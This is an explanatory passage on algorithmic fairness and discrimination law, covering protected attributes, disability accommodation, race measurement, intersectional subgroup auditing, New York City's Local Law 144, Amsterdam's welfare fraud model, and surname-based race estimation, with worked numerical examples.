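Poverty fits the second principle well. The legal philosopher Tarunabh Khaitan, whose work Wachter discusses, asks whether a group suffers substantial and lasting disadvantage in several areas of life, whatever the cause. Poor people clearly do, and Quebec forbids discrimination based on "social condition". But the protection would have to apply only to poor people, since a subsidised housing programme exists to favour them.

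Age fits less well than race as a protected attribute. In *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), the Supreme Court let a state force police officers to retire at 50, partly because everyone can expect to reach old age. A hospital that prefers younger patients might likewise treat people equally over their whole lives, but a hospital that prefers white patients cannot.

Many people would instead point to immutability, the idea that nobody should lose out because of something they did not choose and cannot change. Wachter collects counterexamples. Eye colour is immutable, but no list of protected attributes includes it. People can change their religion, and some disabilities result from a person's own choices, but the law protects both attributes. Khaitan's account therefore covers fundamental choices as well as morally irrelevant traits. A criminal record fits neither version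 well, because it usually results from a choice of little value and the person cannot undo it afterwards. A postcode is easy to change for anyone with money, but most applicants for subsidised housing don't have that money.

American judges have given more weight to a group's political weakness. In a 1938 footnote, the Supreme Court suggested that "discrete and insular minorities" might need the courts because they could not rely on ordinary politics. In *San Antonio v. Rodriguez* (1973), families in a poor Texas school district challenged a funding system that left poor districts with less money. The Court refused to apply strict scrutiny, partly because it could not identify a definite class of victims, since poor families did not all live in poor districts.

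The Court used a similar argument about disability in *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985). It declined to raise the level of scrutiny partly because legislators had passed laws to help people with intellectual disabilities, which suggested that they were not powerless. The Court still struck down the city's permit requirement for a group home because it found that the requirement rested only on irrational prejudice. By this logic, a group weakens its case for protection by the courts when it wins protective legislation. The powerlessness test also does not easily explain why sex receives heightened scrutiny, since women are about half of all voters. People with criminal records would have a strong claim under the test, because most states bar at least those in prison for serious crimes from voting.

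Another common reason for protecting race and sex is that they are irrelevant to merit, though prejudice can make them relevant to profit. An employer who expects customers to avoid a Black salesperson has a commercial motive for not hiring one, but the law still forbids it. Wachter adds that machine learning is designed to find connections that people would miss, so it can make almost anything look relevant, even a liking for the colour green. In a housing programme, "merit" is what a person would gain from a home. Age, disability and poverty may all affect that gain, but they do not deserve less protection as a result.

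Many philosophers also require that the attribute define a socially salient group. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen calls a group salient if people's perceived membership of it matters to how others treat them across a wide range of settings. This explains why people don't campaign against discrimination based on traits such as bushy eyebrows. It does not explain the American statute that forbids employers and health insurers to discriminate by genetic information, since people with a risky gene are not a recognised social group. Postcodes vary in salience, since one estate may have a reputation throughout a town while the neighbouring district has none.

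None of these reasons reproduces any of the lists, because the lists came out of political campaigns. Khaitan's version of the first reason is probably the most useful to a designer, who can test it against evidence. A city can check whether people with criminal records also do badly in jobs, credit and health care. If they do, another refusal adds to an exclusion they already face, so the city should at least measure it. The city may still have a good reason to refuse some of them, but it should have to give that reason.

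### When equal treatment requires different treatment

A group-blind policy can discriminate against disabled people. Under the Fair Housing Act, discrimination includes refusing a reasonable accommodation, meaning a change to rules or services that a disabled person needs for an equal opportunity to use and enjoy a home. A landlord who applies a no-dogs rule to a blind tenant's guide dog treats all tenants alike but normally breaks the law. The EU's employment directive places a similar duty on employers to accommodate disabled people.

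Suppose 8 of the 100 people in the hypothetical city's top class use wheelchairs, and 10 of the 100 homes are free of steps. The city houses the whole class but assigns the homes at random. Each wheelchair user then has a 10% chance of getting a home they can enter, so on average 7.2 of the eight get one they cannot use. This reduces the expected gain by 7.2 × 0.50 = 3.6. An audit of allocation rates would find nothing wrong, since the city offered a home to every member of the class.

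The problem is that the benefit estimate *bᵢ* is the same whichever home person *i* gets. The city needs an estimate *bᵢⱼ* of how much person *i* would gain from home *j*, which it cannot make without knowing who uses a wheelchair. Once it assigns eight of the step-free homes to the wheelchair users, the expected gain returns to 50. Nobody else in the top class loses a home, as some would under parity between groups A and B.

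Some accommodations affect other applicants. If the city ranks people partly by nights spent in shelters, a wheelchair user who slept in a car because no shelter had a ramp will score too low. Counting the nights in the car would correct the score and move someone else down the list. The city does not have to make accommodations that would impose an undue burden or change the basic nature of its programme.

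A constraint on group rates cannot capture the duty to accommodate disability, which depends on what each person needs. A deaf applicant may need an interpreter at the interview, and an applicant with severe anxiety may need more time to accept an offer. A column that records only whether someone is disabled identifies neither need. The Americans with Disabilities Act is also one-sided. It gives nobody a claim for being treated worse because they are not disabled, whereas Title VII protects white and black workers alike. A programmer who reuses the race constraint for disability and changes only the column name will therefore implement the disability rule incorrectly.

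### Groups that no law names

Algorithms also sort people into groups that no legislator has thought of. According to Wachter, Dutch insurers charge more for flats with certain combinations of numbers and letters in their address, such as 4A. Lenders can consider how fast an applicant scrolls through a website or whether they type in capital letters. People can understand these groups, but other groups have no name in any human language, such as people whose photographs share a pattern of pixels or whose mouse movements look similar.

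Wachter accepts that the usual reasons for protection do not apply. People in flats numbered 4A have no history of oppression, face no stigma, and may belong to the group only briefly. An insurer that charges them more does not regard them as inferior. But Wachter argues that they suffer the same harm as people the law already protects, since they lose access to important goods for reasons they cannot control. Wachter calls this *artificial immutability* and gives five sources of it:

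- Opacity: applicants do not know what the system considers.
- Vagueness: a bank says that online behaviour matters but not which behaviour is good.
- Instability: the criteria change as the system learns.
- Involuntariness and invisibility: the system records things such as eye movements, which people do not consciously produce.
- Lack of a social concept: the group means nothing to a human being, so nobody can try to join or leave it.

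Publishing the criteria would solve only part of the problem. A job applicant who learns that software tracks eye movements still cannot control them. Wachter therefore wants decision-makers to justify in advance why their data and inferences are relevant, acceptable and reliable, and wants people to be able to challenge unreasonable inferences afterwards.

One reply is that not every such group is wronged. Sahlgren (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, applies the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson's view that discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful. Disadvantaging women can demean them and reinforce a stigma they also face elsewhere. Disadvantaging people who share an arbitrary trait may do neither, so it may not be objectionable. Sahlgren admits that, on this view, discrimination might in some cases be morally neutral as long as it stays secret,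 but answers that secrecy violates other principles, such as accountability.

There is also little evidence so far that any algorithmic group is worse off across several areas of life. A surcharge on flat 4A is annoying, but it does not affect its tenants' schooling or medical care. The harm would be more serious if many lenders bought the same model and all refused the same person. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, whom Wachter cites, think isolated arbitrary decisions are usually no moral concern but that exclusion on this scale needs a justification. An auditor could look for such exclusion by counting how often the same people are refused, without naming a group.

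Wachter's emphasis on control suits jobs and loans better than goods allocated by need. A student can plan for a university that selects by grades, but a kidney patient does not control the results of a blood test, and a hospital would not want patients to control them. If housing applicants could easily change their scores, homes would go to those who knew how to change them. Wachter allows for justified exceptions, but in need-based allocation they would be the norm. The demand for a proven connection between the criterion and the decision works well in both settings. A house number, for example, would probably fail it.

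### Race as a column of data

Once the designer has chosen race, the software needs a value for each applicant. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, criticize fairness research for usually treating race as a fixed attribute of a person, like height. They describe it as a product of institutions and social relations that could have developed differently. Until 1960, for example, American census interviewers generally decided what race people were. The census then began asking people to classify themselves, so the race column came to record how people identified themselves instead of how interviewers saw them.

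A dataset's race column might contain any of several things that the sociologist Wendy Roth distinguishes: the identity a person would give in their own words, the box they tick on a form, the race strangers assume from their appearance or accent, the race they think strangers assume, or a physical feature such as skin colour. These can differ for one person, and each suits a different question. Self-description helps to explain how people vote, while studying discrimination by landlords requires data on what the landlords saw.

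The size of a measured gap can depend on whether group membership is self-reported or perceived by others. Suppose landlords accept 90% of the applicants they perceive as group A and 60% of those they perceive as group B, while the city records the group each applicant reports. If landlords perceive 10% of self-reported A applicants as B and 20% of self-reported B applicants as A, the city's records will show acceptance rates of 87% for A and 66% for B, a gap of 21 points instead of 30.

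Researchers often do not know which version of race their data records. One of the field's best-known datasets contains risk scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica used it to argue that the scores were biased against Black people. Hanna and colleagues asked a ProPublica journalist how the county had determined each defendant's race, and he did not know. Race can even result partly from the process under study. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which people who had been arrested or lost a job were more likely to describe themselves afterwards as belonging to a lower-status race.

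Their objection also applies to fairness constraints. A formula that equalises rates between groups A and B works the same way if the labels are swapped, so it ignores the hierarchy between the groups. They would keep the race column, because without it nobody could measure the disparity. They ask researchers to explain how they measured race and why, to use more than one measure where possible, and to study the practices that disadvantage people. They cite a survey of 13 American police jurisdictions with predictive policing systems, which found, without needing a racial breakdown of the predictions, that nine had used data from periods when they were under investigation for unlawful or biased policing.

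### Same features, different group

Much of the mathematics of fairness compares two people who differ only in their group. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this comparison often makes no sense. They begin with graduate admissions at Berkeley, where 44% of men and 35% of women were accepted. The gap vanished within individual departments, because women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into.

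The computer scientist Judea Pearl analyses such cases with a diagram of arrows. One arrow runs from sex to admission, and another from sex to choice of department, which also affects admission. To isolate the first arrow, the *direct effect* of sex, the analyst imagines that everyone applies to the mathematics department and asks whether changing each applicant's sex would change the decision. This works only if the diagram is *modular*, meaning that the analyst can alter one arrow without changing the others or the meaning of "sex".

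Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that some of these arrows do not represent causes. They compare sex with being Catholic. Belief in the Pope's authority and attendance at Sunday Mass are part of what Catholicism is, so they cannot be effects of some separate Catholic trait. If all Catholics began attending synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. In their view, sex as a social category also consists partly of facts such as which subjects people think suit men. An analyst who holds those facts fixed and changes only "sex" has removed part of what they wanted to study.

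They support this with an example about earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is being irrational and unkind, but is not contributing to a pattern in which such people are steered away from certain careers and paid less. Sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because such a pattern exists for sex. If sex were merely a bodily trait like earlobe shape, the arrow from sex to admission would be no more troubling than the arrow from earlobes.

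The argument affects which applicants count as equals. Suppose two applicants in the hypothetical city, one of them from group B, have each spent 20 nights in a shelter. Shelter staff often mistreat members of B, who therefore go only when they have no other choice. The same 20 nights then indicate greater need in the applicant from B. A policy that gives both applicants the same chance formally satisfies equal treatment of equals, although their needs differ.

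Hu and Kohler-Hausmann report that Pearl defended causal methods against earlier critics of modularity by arguing that an analyst can reason about an intervention that nobody could carry out. They respond that the difficulty is conceptual, not practical, and compare it to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves something that is no longer water. Hanna and colleagues describe a different defence by Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, who treat race as a "bundle of sticks", some of which a researcher can change separately. In one well-known experiment, researchers sent employers similar CVs under typically Black and typically white names. The experiment gave evidence about how employers behave even though it changed only a name, not anyone's race.

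Under the second defence, an auditor can still change the group column and rerun the city's program to see whether it uses that column. The formula for a group-blind policy needs only this comparison. The argument also doesn't rule out Xiang's test of whether a company would have hired a woman if it had thought she was a man, since that test concerns the company's response to a signal. But it is a strong objection to the version in which she was born male, because no data can show which of the resulting differences in her life the analyst should leave alone.

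Hu (2024), in *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, asks when a decision based on a factor correlated with race is a decision based on race, and calls this puzzle under-appreciated. If living in certain neighbourhoods is part of what race means in a segregated city, a rule about postcodes is not obviously neutral. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that this broad view of race and sex undermines the usual grounds for separating intentional discrimination from disparate impact. They add that acting on sex in this broad sense is not always wrong, so a moral theory still has to identify the wrongful cases.

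Courts could not easily adopt the broad sense, because it would expose most public programmes to the kind of challenge the Supreme Court wanted to avoid in *Washington v. Davis*. A designer has more freedom, and can treat a postcode as neutral when checking the program's inputs but still ask, before using it, how people came to live there.

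## Which groups count, and who belongs to them

A designer who has decided to protect race and sex must also choose whether to check them separately or together. An American court faced this choice in 1976 in a case about layoffs at a General Motors plant in St. Louis.

### Race and sex together

Until May 1970, General Motors kept women off most of the plant's assembly line. Some women worked in the room that produced seats and upholstery, but the only Black woman at the plant before 1970 was a janitor. The company then hired 154 Black women in four years, 137 of them in 1973. When a recession came, the company cut its workforce from 8,561 to 6,378 in January 1974, starting with the newest employees, and every Black woman in production lost her job.

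Five Black women sued General Motors, arguing that its "last hired, first fired" rule prolonged the effects of the company's earlier discrimination. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), a federal district judge held that they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". The judge rejected the sex claim partly because General Motors had hired women before 1964, though they were white. He said the race claim belonged in another lawsuit. He also feared that accepting Black women as a class would lead to endless new classes, "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

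The appeals court in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977) did not fully accept the district court's reasoning but upheld part of the result because of two new Supreme Court decisions. The case is famous mainly because the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used it to introduce the idea of intersectionality. She argued in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) that the district court protected Black women only where their experience matched that of white women or Black men.

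Crenshaw noticed that white men who sue for discrimination also combine a race and a sex. If they had to argue race and sex separately, an employer could answer the race claim by pointing to white women it had treated well, and the sex claim by pointing to Black men it had treated well. Crenshaw found no court that had rejected a white man's claim for this reason.

Some courts accepted combined claims of race and sex discrimination, including a federal appeals court in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980). But a Black woman could still fail to prove disparate impact with statistics. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), a court refused to let a Black woman represent all the women at her company because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. She then had to rely on figures for Black women alone. The court said that promoting two more Black women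 to supervisor would have produced the expected number, and it would not treat so small a shortfall as proof.

The hypothetical city can make the same mistake as the district court. Suppose half the applicants in each group are women, and the city gives out its 100 homes as follows.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 of 300 (16.7%) | 10 of 300 (3.3%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| Group B | 0 of 200 (0%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
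| Total | 50 of 500 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

The two racial groups have exactly equal allocation rates, and so do men and women. Yet no man from group B gets a home.

Parity by race and sex still leaves one number free. If *t* homes go to men in group A, then 60 − *t* must go to women in A, 50 − *t* to men in B and *t* − 10 to women in B. Any *t* from 10 to 50 satisfies both constraints. At 30, all four groups have a rate of 10%. At 50, men in B get no homes, and at 10, women in B get none. Software that maximises total benefit will pick the *t* that gives the highest total, so the city could arrive at this table without anyone intending to exclude men from group B.

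### Searching for the worst-treated group

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, use almost the same example, a rule that accepts only Black men and white women. They call the problem *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Their remedy is to set limits for a large family of subgroups, such as every combination of the protected attributes. For each subgroup *g*, they require

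*α*(*g*) × *β*(*g*) ≤ *γ*,

where *α* is the subgroup's share of the population, *β* is the difference between its allocation rate and the overall rate, and *γ* is the tolerance.

In the hypothetical city, men in group B are 20% of the 1,000 applicants, and their rate is 10 percentage points below average. The product is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so these men receive 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 fewer homes than their proportional share. The tolerance therefore limits how many homes any subgroup may miss out on.

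The limit gives little protection to small groups when the resource is scarce. If *γ* is 0.005, any subgroup may receive five fewer homes than expected. A subgroup of 50 people would expect only five homes, so the city could refuse everyone in it and stay within the limit. Kearns and colleagues accept some such leniency because data on very small groups is unreliable.

They also exclude groups that an auditor could define only after seeing the results. Otherwise, someone could always object that "the people who were refused" had an allocation rate of zero. The family must contain only groups that the protected attributes define in a reasonably simple way.

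What the auditor finds depends on how broad a family of groups the city chooses to check. If the city checks only groups defined by single attributes and their combinations, the largest shortfall is 20 homes. If it also checks groups that merge two combinations, it can count the men in B and the women in A as one group. Those 500 people would expect 50 homes but received 10, a shortfall of 40.

An auditor can check every combination by hand when there are two attributes, but needs a search method when there are many. One method is to score each refused applicant +0.1, the overall allocation rate, and each housed applicant 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. A group's total score is its shortfall in homes. For women in group A, the total is 290 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.9 = 20. The auditor looks for the group with the highest total. This requires only the applicants' protected attributes and the decisions, not the other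 data the city used.

Auditing is a machine-learning problem, because the auditor looks for a rule that predicts refusals from protected attributes. If such a rule exists, some groups fare worse than others. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing is essentially equivalent to *weak agnostic learning*, the task of finding a rule that beats guessing whenever a given family of rules contains one that does. Computer scientists believe that no fast method can always solve this task, even for simple families such as combinations of yes-or-no traits. But standard methods such as regression often do well on real data, and an auditor can use them to look for a rule that predicts refusals.

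To build a fair model, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two programs, a Learner and an Auditor. The version they tested works as follows:

1. The Auditor finds the group that the Learner's models so far, taken together, treat most unfairly.
2. If the unfairness exceeds *γ*, the Auditor adds a penalty for it.
3. The Learner trains a new model that balances accuracy against the average of all the penalties so far.
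4. After many rounds, the final policy picks one of the Learner's models at random for each decision.

They proved that a slower version of the game comes close to the most accurate fair policy in a reasonable number of rounds, provided both programs solve their tasks perfectly. Real programs use approximations, so the proof does not cover the experiments.

The main test used records of 1,994 American communities. The model predicted which ones had high rates of violent crime, and the researchers treated 18 attributes as protected, most of them measures of racial make-up and of income by race. They compared false positive rates, the share of low-crime communities wrongly labelled as high-crime. Without a fairness limit, the model misclassified 12% of communities. Eliminating all the unfairness the Auditor could find raised this to about 21%, while a model that always predicted "low crime"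 would misclassify 30%.

A compromise sacrificed much less accuracy. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), the same team reported that accepting an error rate of 16% was enough to cut the worst unfairness score from 0.026 to less than 0.005. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, that would reduce a gap of 26 percentage points to less than 5.

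The 2018 study also tested whether checking one attribute at a time is enough in practice. On three of four datasets, models trained that way were much less fair to subgroups than models trained with the Auditor. On the fourth, a set of law students' bar exam results, fairness on single attributes brought subgroup fairness with almost no extra effort. The researchers measured everything on the training data, so the results may be worse for new people. On one dataset, the game had not settled after about 180,000 rounds.

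### More attributes, fewer people

The judge in the General Motors case was right that combining attributes multiplies the number of groups. If each attribute has two values, *d* attributes divide the applicants into 2^*d* combinations, or cells. The next table applies this to the hypothetical city's 1,000 applicants and 100 homes, assuming the cells are about equal in size.

| Attributes | Cells | Applicants per cell | Homes per cell | Cells with no home in a fair lottery |
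|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 500 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 250 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 125 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 3.1 | about 1 |
| 7 | 128 | 8 | 0.8 | about 56 |

With seven attributes, a fair lottery would give nothing to nearly half the cells, so a cell that received nothing would not be evidence of discrimination. The four-fifths rule is unreliable even with four cells. If the city held a lottery and compared groups A and B, the impact ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance about a quarter of the time. If it compared the lowest and highest of the four race-and-sex cells, the ratio would fall below 0.8 more than 80% of the time.

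Kearns and colleagues point out that the data needed to estimate all the subgroup figures grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of subgroups doubles with each one. This is true for their measure because it gives small groups little weight, so the result does not help an official who wants to know the allocation rate in a subgroup of eight people.

Small cells also weaken the guarantees of fairness software. In the clustering method of Bera and colleagues, limits on older people and on women do not protect older women unless the user enters them as a separate group. The method can miss any limit by up to 4Δ + 3 people per cluster, where Δ is the largest number of groups that one person belongs to. With race and sex as separate attributes, this is 11 people. Adding the combined groups raises it to 15, although women in group B would expect only 20 homes.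 In experiments, however, the method almost never missed a limit by more than 3 people.

Analysts often merge groups that have few members. The Los Angeles housing data of Tang and colleagues had a small category of "other" racial groups. Merging makes the totals more stable but can hide a gap between the merged groups. Suppose a category called "other" contains 60 people from one community and 20 from another, and the city houses 8 of the 60 and none of the 20. The category's rate is 10%, the same as the city's, so the allocation would satisfy a parity constraint that treats "other" as one group.

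A city should therefore record the detailed groups even if it publishes only the merged ones. It can then combine several years of results for each group, or read the files of a small group whose applications keep failing. If eight people from one group apply each year and none ever gets a home, the city has good reason to ask why, even without a significance test.

The city can audit by cell without setting a separate cut-off for each cell. Separate cut-offs would classify applicants by both race and sex, which would raise the legal objections to group-specific cut-offs for race and again for sex. The city can instead use the audit's finding to look for a faulty question or a wrong estimate of gain.

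### New York City's combined ratios

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for sex and race combined. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Before using such software, an employer must have had an independent auditor check it within the past year and must publish a summary of the results, including these ratios.

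The law does not apply to housing, but its format would show the problem in the hypothetical city. Women in group B have the highest allocation rate, so the auditor would divide every other rate by theirs.

| Comparison | Impact ratio |
|---|---|
| Group B to group A | 1.00 |
| Women to men | 1.00 |
| Men in A to women in B | 0.83 |
| Women in A to women in B | 0.17 |
| Men in B to women in B | 0.00 |

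The law uses the seven racial and ethnic categories from a federal employment form, which make 14 combinations with sex. An auditor may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still report its size and selection rate. In a pool of 1,000 applicants, a category of 20 people would be just large enough to include. If the employer selected a tenth of the applicants at random, there would be about a one in eight chance that nobody in that category was selected, which would make its ratio zero.

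Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so these chance results do less harm than they would under a fixed threshold. An employer with a low ratio has to publish it but can keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

### Did Amsterdam move the bias?

Reducing a gap for one group may also create a gap for another. Amsterdam's welfare department spent several years on Smart Check, a model that scored benefit applications to decide which ones to investigate. The scarce resource was investigators' time, which applicants wanted to avoid. Investigations could delay payments and lead to unannounced home visits, and more than half found no wrongdoing.

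According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality, age and likely proxies such as postcodes. The city aimed to spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups.

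The model failed that standard in its first test, in May 2022. It wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities at almost twice the rate of those with Western ones, and men at a rate 14% higher than women. The city also checked its own caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Replacing the caseworkers with the first model would therefore have shifted the burden from Dutch nationals and women to foreign nationals and men.

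The team then reweighted the training data so that applicants with non-Western nationalities whose applications contained meaningful errors counted for less, and their Western counterparts counted for more. Afterwards, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and journalists who analysed the model confirmed this.

The city went ahead with a pilot on real applications, then scrapped the system. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) attributes the decision to biases that "remained" in the pilot, including one against women. But the first model had been biased against men, so the bias against women must have appeared later.

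The correction could have caused this. Suppose honest applicants divide equally into four groups, and a model wrongly flags the following shares of each group.

| Honest applicants | Wrongly flagged before reweighting | Wrongly flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Western men | 20% | 8% |
| Non-Western women | 12% | 12% |
| Western men | 10% | 8% |
| Western women | 6% | 12% |

Before the correction, the model wrongly flags 16% of non-Western and 8% of Western applicants. Afterwards it wrongly flags 10% of each group. But the rate falls from 15% to 8% for men and rises from 9% to 12% for women. This could happen if many of the Western applicants with errors were women, since giving those cases more weight would lead the model to flag applicants with traits common among women. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes research in which reweighting and other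 common methods often met the limits for single attributes but left large gaps for combined groups.

These figures are invented, though, and the real ones do not show what caused the change in Amsterdam. The people who applied during the pilot may have differed from those in the training data, which covered only people the city had chosen to investigate. To separate these causes, the city would have needed to run the old and new models on the same live applications, investigate everyone either model flagged, and compare the errors for each combination of nationality and sex.

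A similar reversal happened in Kearns and colleagues' crime experiment. The first model wrongly labelled majority-white communities as violent too often. By the seventh round, it was doing the same to majority-Black communities, and by the thirteenth the bias had switched back. The swings then shrank. After about 1,300 rounds, the largest unfairness score among the 400 subgroups the researchers checked had fallen from 0.028 to less than 0.0028. One correction may well overshoot, so a city should repeat the whole audit after each change, including for groups that seemed to be doing well.

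Some people thought Amsterdam should not have tried to correct the model at all. The city's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Distributing wrongful investigations equally would not have answered that objection.

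### Estimating who belongs

Amsterdam tested whether its welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check this for its own model. Such a check requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and many organisations have no record of it.

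American auditors often fill the gap by estimating race from a person's surname and address. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with census figures on how people with a given surname describe their race, then updates them with the make-up of the person's neighbourhood. For two groups, Bayes' theorem gives

P(B | surname, address) = P(B | surname) × P(address | B) / [P(B | surname) × P(address | B) + P(A | surname) × P(address | A)].

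Suppose that 30% of the people with a certain surname belong to group B and 70% to group A. As in the earlier neighbourhood example, 80% of group B and 20% of group A live on the city's east side. For someone with this surname on the east side, the probability of belonging to B is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24/0.38, or about 63%.

On the west side it is 0.06/0.62, or about 10%. The calculation assumes that members of a group are equally likely to live on the east side whatever their surname. That assumption can fail if, for example, a surname is typical of recent immigrants who live close together.

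Errors in these estimates affect the measured gap. Under the city's ranking by gain, the true allocation rates are 12.5% for group A and 6.25% for group B. An auditor might know only where applicants live. The east side has 440 applicants, 120 from A and 320 from B, and 35 of the 440 receive homes. The west side has 560 applicants, 480 from A and 80 from B, and 65 of the 560 receive homes.

| How the auditor assigns people to groups | Rate for A | Rate for B | Gap in points |
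|---|---|---|---|
| True membership | 12.5% | 6.25% | 6.25 |
| West side counted as A, east side as B | 11.6% | 8.0% | 3.7 |
| Each person split between A and B by probability | 10.9% | 8.7% | 2.2 |

Both estimates make the gap look smaller. When the auditor puts each person in one group, the general rule is

measured gap = true gap × (share of true A among people labelled A − share of true A among people labelled B).

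Here the bracket is 0.857 − 0.273 = 0.584, so the auditor sees only 58% of the real gap. An auditor who knew these error rates could divide the observed gap by 0.584 to recover the real one.

But the rule holds only if an applicant's chance of a home depends on their true group and not also on the information used to assign the label. Suppose the city instead gave out all 100 homes by lottery among people on the west side. The true rates would be 14.3% for A and 3.6% for B, a gap of 10.7 points. The auditor would see 17.9% and 0%, a gap of 17.9 points. An estimated gap can therefore be too small or too large, and a designer who constrains the estimate to zero may leave a real gap.

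The errors vary by group. American surnames identify many Hispanic and Asian people well but separate Black and white people less reliably, so the estimate for Black people depends heavily on the neighbourhood. The method is likely to count a Black family in a mostly white suburb as white. It therefore suits totals for large groups better than decisions about individuals. New York City does not accept it for audits under Local Law 144, because the city's guidance bars auditors from using inferred demographic data. Auditors therefore leave applicants whose race or sex is unknown out of the ratios.

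### Rules on collecting the data

Asking people which groups they belong to is more accurate than estimating it, but the law often restricts asking. American lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, except on mortgages, where federal law requires most large lenders to request it. An auditor comparing approval rates for car loans by race therefore usually has to estimate each applicant's race. The restriction was meant to stop loan officers from using race in their decisions, but it also makes discrimination harder to detect.

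European data protection law has a similar effect. The General Data Protection Regulation bans processing data on racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Sex and nationality are not on this list, but nationality is a poor substitute for ethnic origin. A Dutch citizen whose parents came from Morocco would count as Dutch in Amsterdam's comparison of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

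The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems process these sensitive kinds of data if strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those used to decide who is eligible for public benefits. Providers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit access to the sensitive data, keep it from other organisations, and delete it once the bias has been corrected.

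The exception is useful but leaves gaps. It permits the use of sensitive data but does not require applicants to supply it, and people who distrust an agency may refuse. As adopted, it also covers the provider of a system but not an organisation that only uses it. A city that buys its software would have to rely on the supplier's tests, which may use data from a different population.

On 21 July 2026, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which employers count their workers by sex, race and type of job. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) reports that the requirement dates from 1966 and applies to companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50. The reports typically cover more than 50 million workers at 73,000 employers. The public had 30 days to comment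 before a final decision.

The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may promote racial stereotyping and encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Critics of the four-fifths rule similarly worry that employers will make decisions to meet a numerical target. Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups replied that the agency would lose an important tool for finding patterns of discrimination. The agency receives more than 88,000 complaints a year and has used the reports to set priorities.

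The reports cannot show whether an employer's selection rule is fair, because they count employees and not applicants. But they do count combined groups, such as Black women, which reveals differences that do not appear in counts by sex alone. Women held 34.5% of executive and senior manager posts in 2023, up from 29.2% a decade earlier. By 2023, white and Asian women were no longer underrepresented in those posts compared with their share of the workforce, but Black and Hispanic women still were, by a wide margin.

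The proposal could also affect New York City, because Local Law 144 takes its racial and ethnic categories from this federal form. If the commission abolishes the requirement, employers in the city will have to audit their software using categories from a report they no longer file, unless the city writes its own list.
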